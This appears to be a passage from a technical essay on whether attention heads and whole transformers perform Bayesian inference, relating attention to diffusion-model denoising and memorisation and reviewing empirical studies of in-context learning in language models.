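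Trained diffusion models usually produce new images, so they must depart from the exact denoiser, which pulls samples sharply towards individual training points. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) control the size of the error in a two-dimensional model and find that errors smooth out this pull. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) attributes part of this departure to timing. A network large enough to memorise first learns to generate good new images and only later starts to reproduce the training images, so stopping early prevents memorisation. With enough training images for a network of a given size, the architecture itself prevents it.

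Researchers have not settled on a single explanation of how diffusion models generalise. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of explanation. It also reports that diffusion models with different architectures produce nearly the same images from the same starting noise, both when they memorise and when they generalise. Attention alone is therefore unlikely to explain how these models generalise.

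If the exact formula memorises and departures from it generalise, a proof that attention computes the formula exactly seems to count against using the Bayesian reading to explain generalisation.

Suppose the two training values are 1.0 and 1.4, and a new true value of 1.15 is observed with noise of standard deviation 0.01. If true values follow a smooth distribution, the best estimate is close to 1.15, but the exact denoiser for the two impulses returns 1.00. One remedy is to widen each impulse into a Gaussian with variance 0.01, which gives an estimate of 1.149 for an observation of 1.15. NVIB makes the same kind of change when it gives context vectors a width.

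### What changes when the impulses are context vectors

Context vectors come from the current prompt, so a head that returns one of them exactly has copied from its input. Tasks often require this, for example when a name from earlier in a text has to be repeated. The impulses also change with each prompt, whereas a diffusion model's training images are the same for everything it generates.

When a diffusion model generates an image, the noise falls towards zero while the number of training images stays the same. But in an attention head, the noise variance stays fixed while the number of context vectors can grow, which is the case Smart and colleagues' theorem covers. They also found that a single attention update gave better estimates than exact retrieval of a context vector.

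The problem returns when the true vector is absent from the context and few context vectors lie within about one noise standard deviation of the query. Suppose 500 context vectors are spread evenly over a unit cube, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the number of context vectors within 0.1 of a typical query in every coordinate is about 100 if the cube has one dimension, about 20 if it has two, and fewer than one if it has four. With so few nearby vectors to average, the head's output depends heavily on which vectors the prompt happens to contain.

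The identity also does not prevent a transformer from memorising its training data in its weights. When Llama-3.1-8B reproduces the passages of *Animal Farm* that El Zein, Kumar and Henderson extracted, its attention weights are posterior probabilities, just as they are when it generates new text. The identity therefore cannot explain why a model reproduces training data instead of generating something new.

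### Bayesian inference by a whole model

A separate line of research asks whether a transformer as a whole performs Bayesian inference over tasks. In a single head, the unknown is a vector and the prior consists of impulses at the context vectors. For a whole model, the unknown is the task or source $\theta$ that generated the text, and the prior reflects the tasks in the training data. The output is a probability for every possible next token:

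$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid x_{1:t})\, d\theta$$

Neither kind of inference guarantees the other. The heads of an untrained transformer satisfy the algebraic identity before the model has learned anything about a task. Conversely, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that the Bayesian prediction minimises the usual training loss for every architecture. In their experiments Mamba, which has no attention, tracked the hidden states behind a sequence very well.

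A coin example shows how the two levels can fit together. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 0.667$ after 3 heads in 4 flips, and 0.749 after 300 heads in 400 flips. An attention head that gives all the flips equal weight returns 0.75 both times, because the averaging that lets attention accept any number of vectors also discards how many there were.

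A start token with a value of 0.5 and twice the weight of a flip solves the problem, since $(3 + 2 \times 0.5)/(4 + 2) = 0.667$. It plays the same role as NVIB's prior component. But the prior over biases is then stored in the start token's learned score and value, and the flips in the prompt supply only the evidence. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) describes a more general arrangement, in which attention selects and accumulates the relevant statistics and the MLP blocks turn them into a forecast that suits the prior.

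Small transformers trained on artificial tasks can come very close to the Bayesian prediction. Agarwal and colleagues tested a transformer on random one-to-one mappings between 20 symbols. The training set contained 100,000 of the roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible mappings, so the model could not succeed by memorising them. Its uncertainty matched the exact Bayesian value to within about a thousandth of a bit. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) finds that the remaining gap depends on the number of training prompts and their length.

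In their most demanding test, Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences in which each token encodes a pair of symbols from two independent random processes. They then scrambled the token labels so that the two processes no longer looked independent. A Bayesian predictor that keeps its training prior can never fully adapt to this change, and in one setting its excess loss should approach 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor had an excess loss of 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. The agreement is good evidence of Bayesian inference, but it also shows that such inference can generalise badly when the new source lies outside the family used in training.

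Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether transformers are Bayesian when they learn from context which of several options gives the highest reward, and found that they were not. A Bayesian model should treat two histories alike if they contain the same relevant information. Its predictions should also stay the same on average when it extends a history with its own predictions. All the models violated the first condition, and the variants that could generate rewards also violated the second, even when their decisions were nearly as good as those of a standard Bayesian method. Forcing the models to ignore the order of the history did not remove the violations. The mixture form makes a single head insensitive to order, but these results show that this property is not enough to make a whole model Bayesian.

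Pretrained language models are further from the ideal. *BayesBench* (2026) gave them up to 100 coin flips and asked for the next one. They usually changed their predictions in the right direction but by the wrong amount, with smaller models too cautious and larger ones often overconfident. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly. Its average answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Such settling is necessary for coherent Bayesian prediction but does not prove it. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that sensitivity to the order of equivalent examples rules out exact Bayesian prediction, though the loss can still be close to the Bayesian one on average.

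Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked language models to identify fictional proteins from noisy measurements, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. The models' answers were far from the exact posterior when they didn't reason first, but the better models came close to it when they reasoned in writing. In a harder version without an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded once it could run code. The models did this by writing out the likelihoods and applying Bayes' rule, or by programming a simulation, so their success is little evidence of whether the averages inside their attention heads denoise anything.
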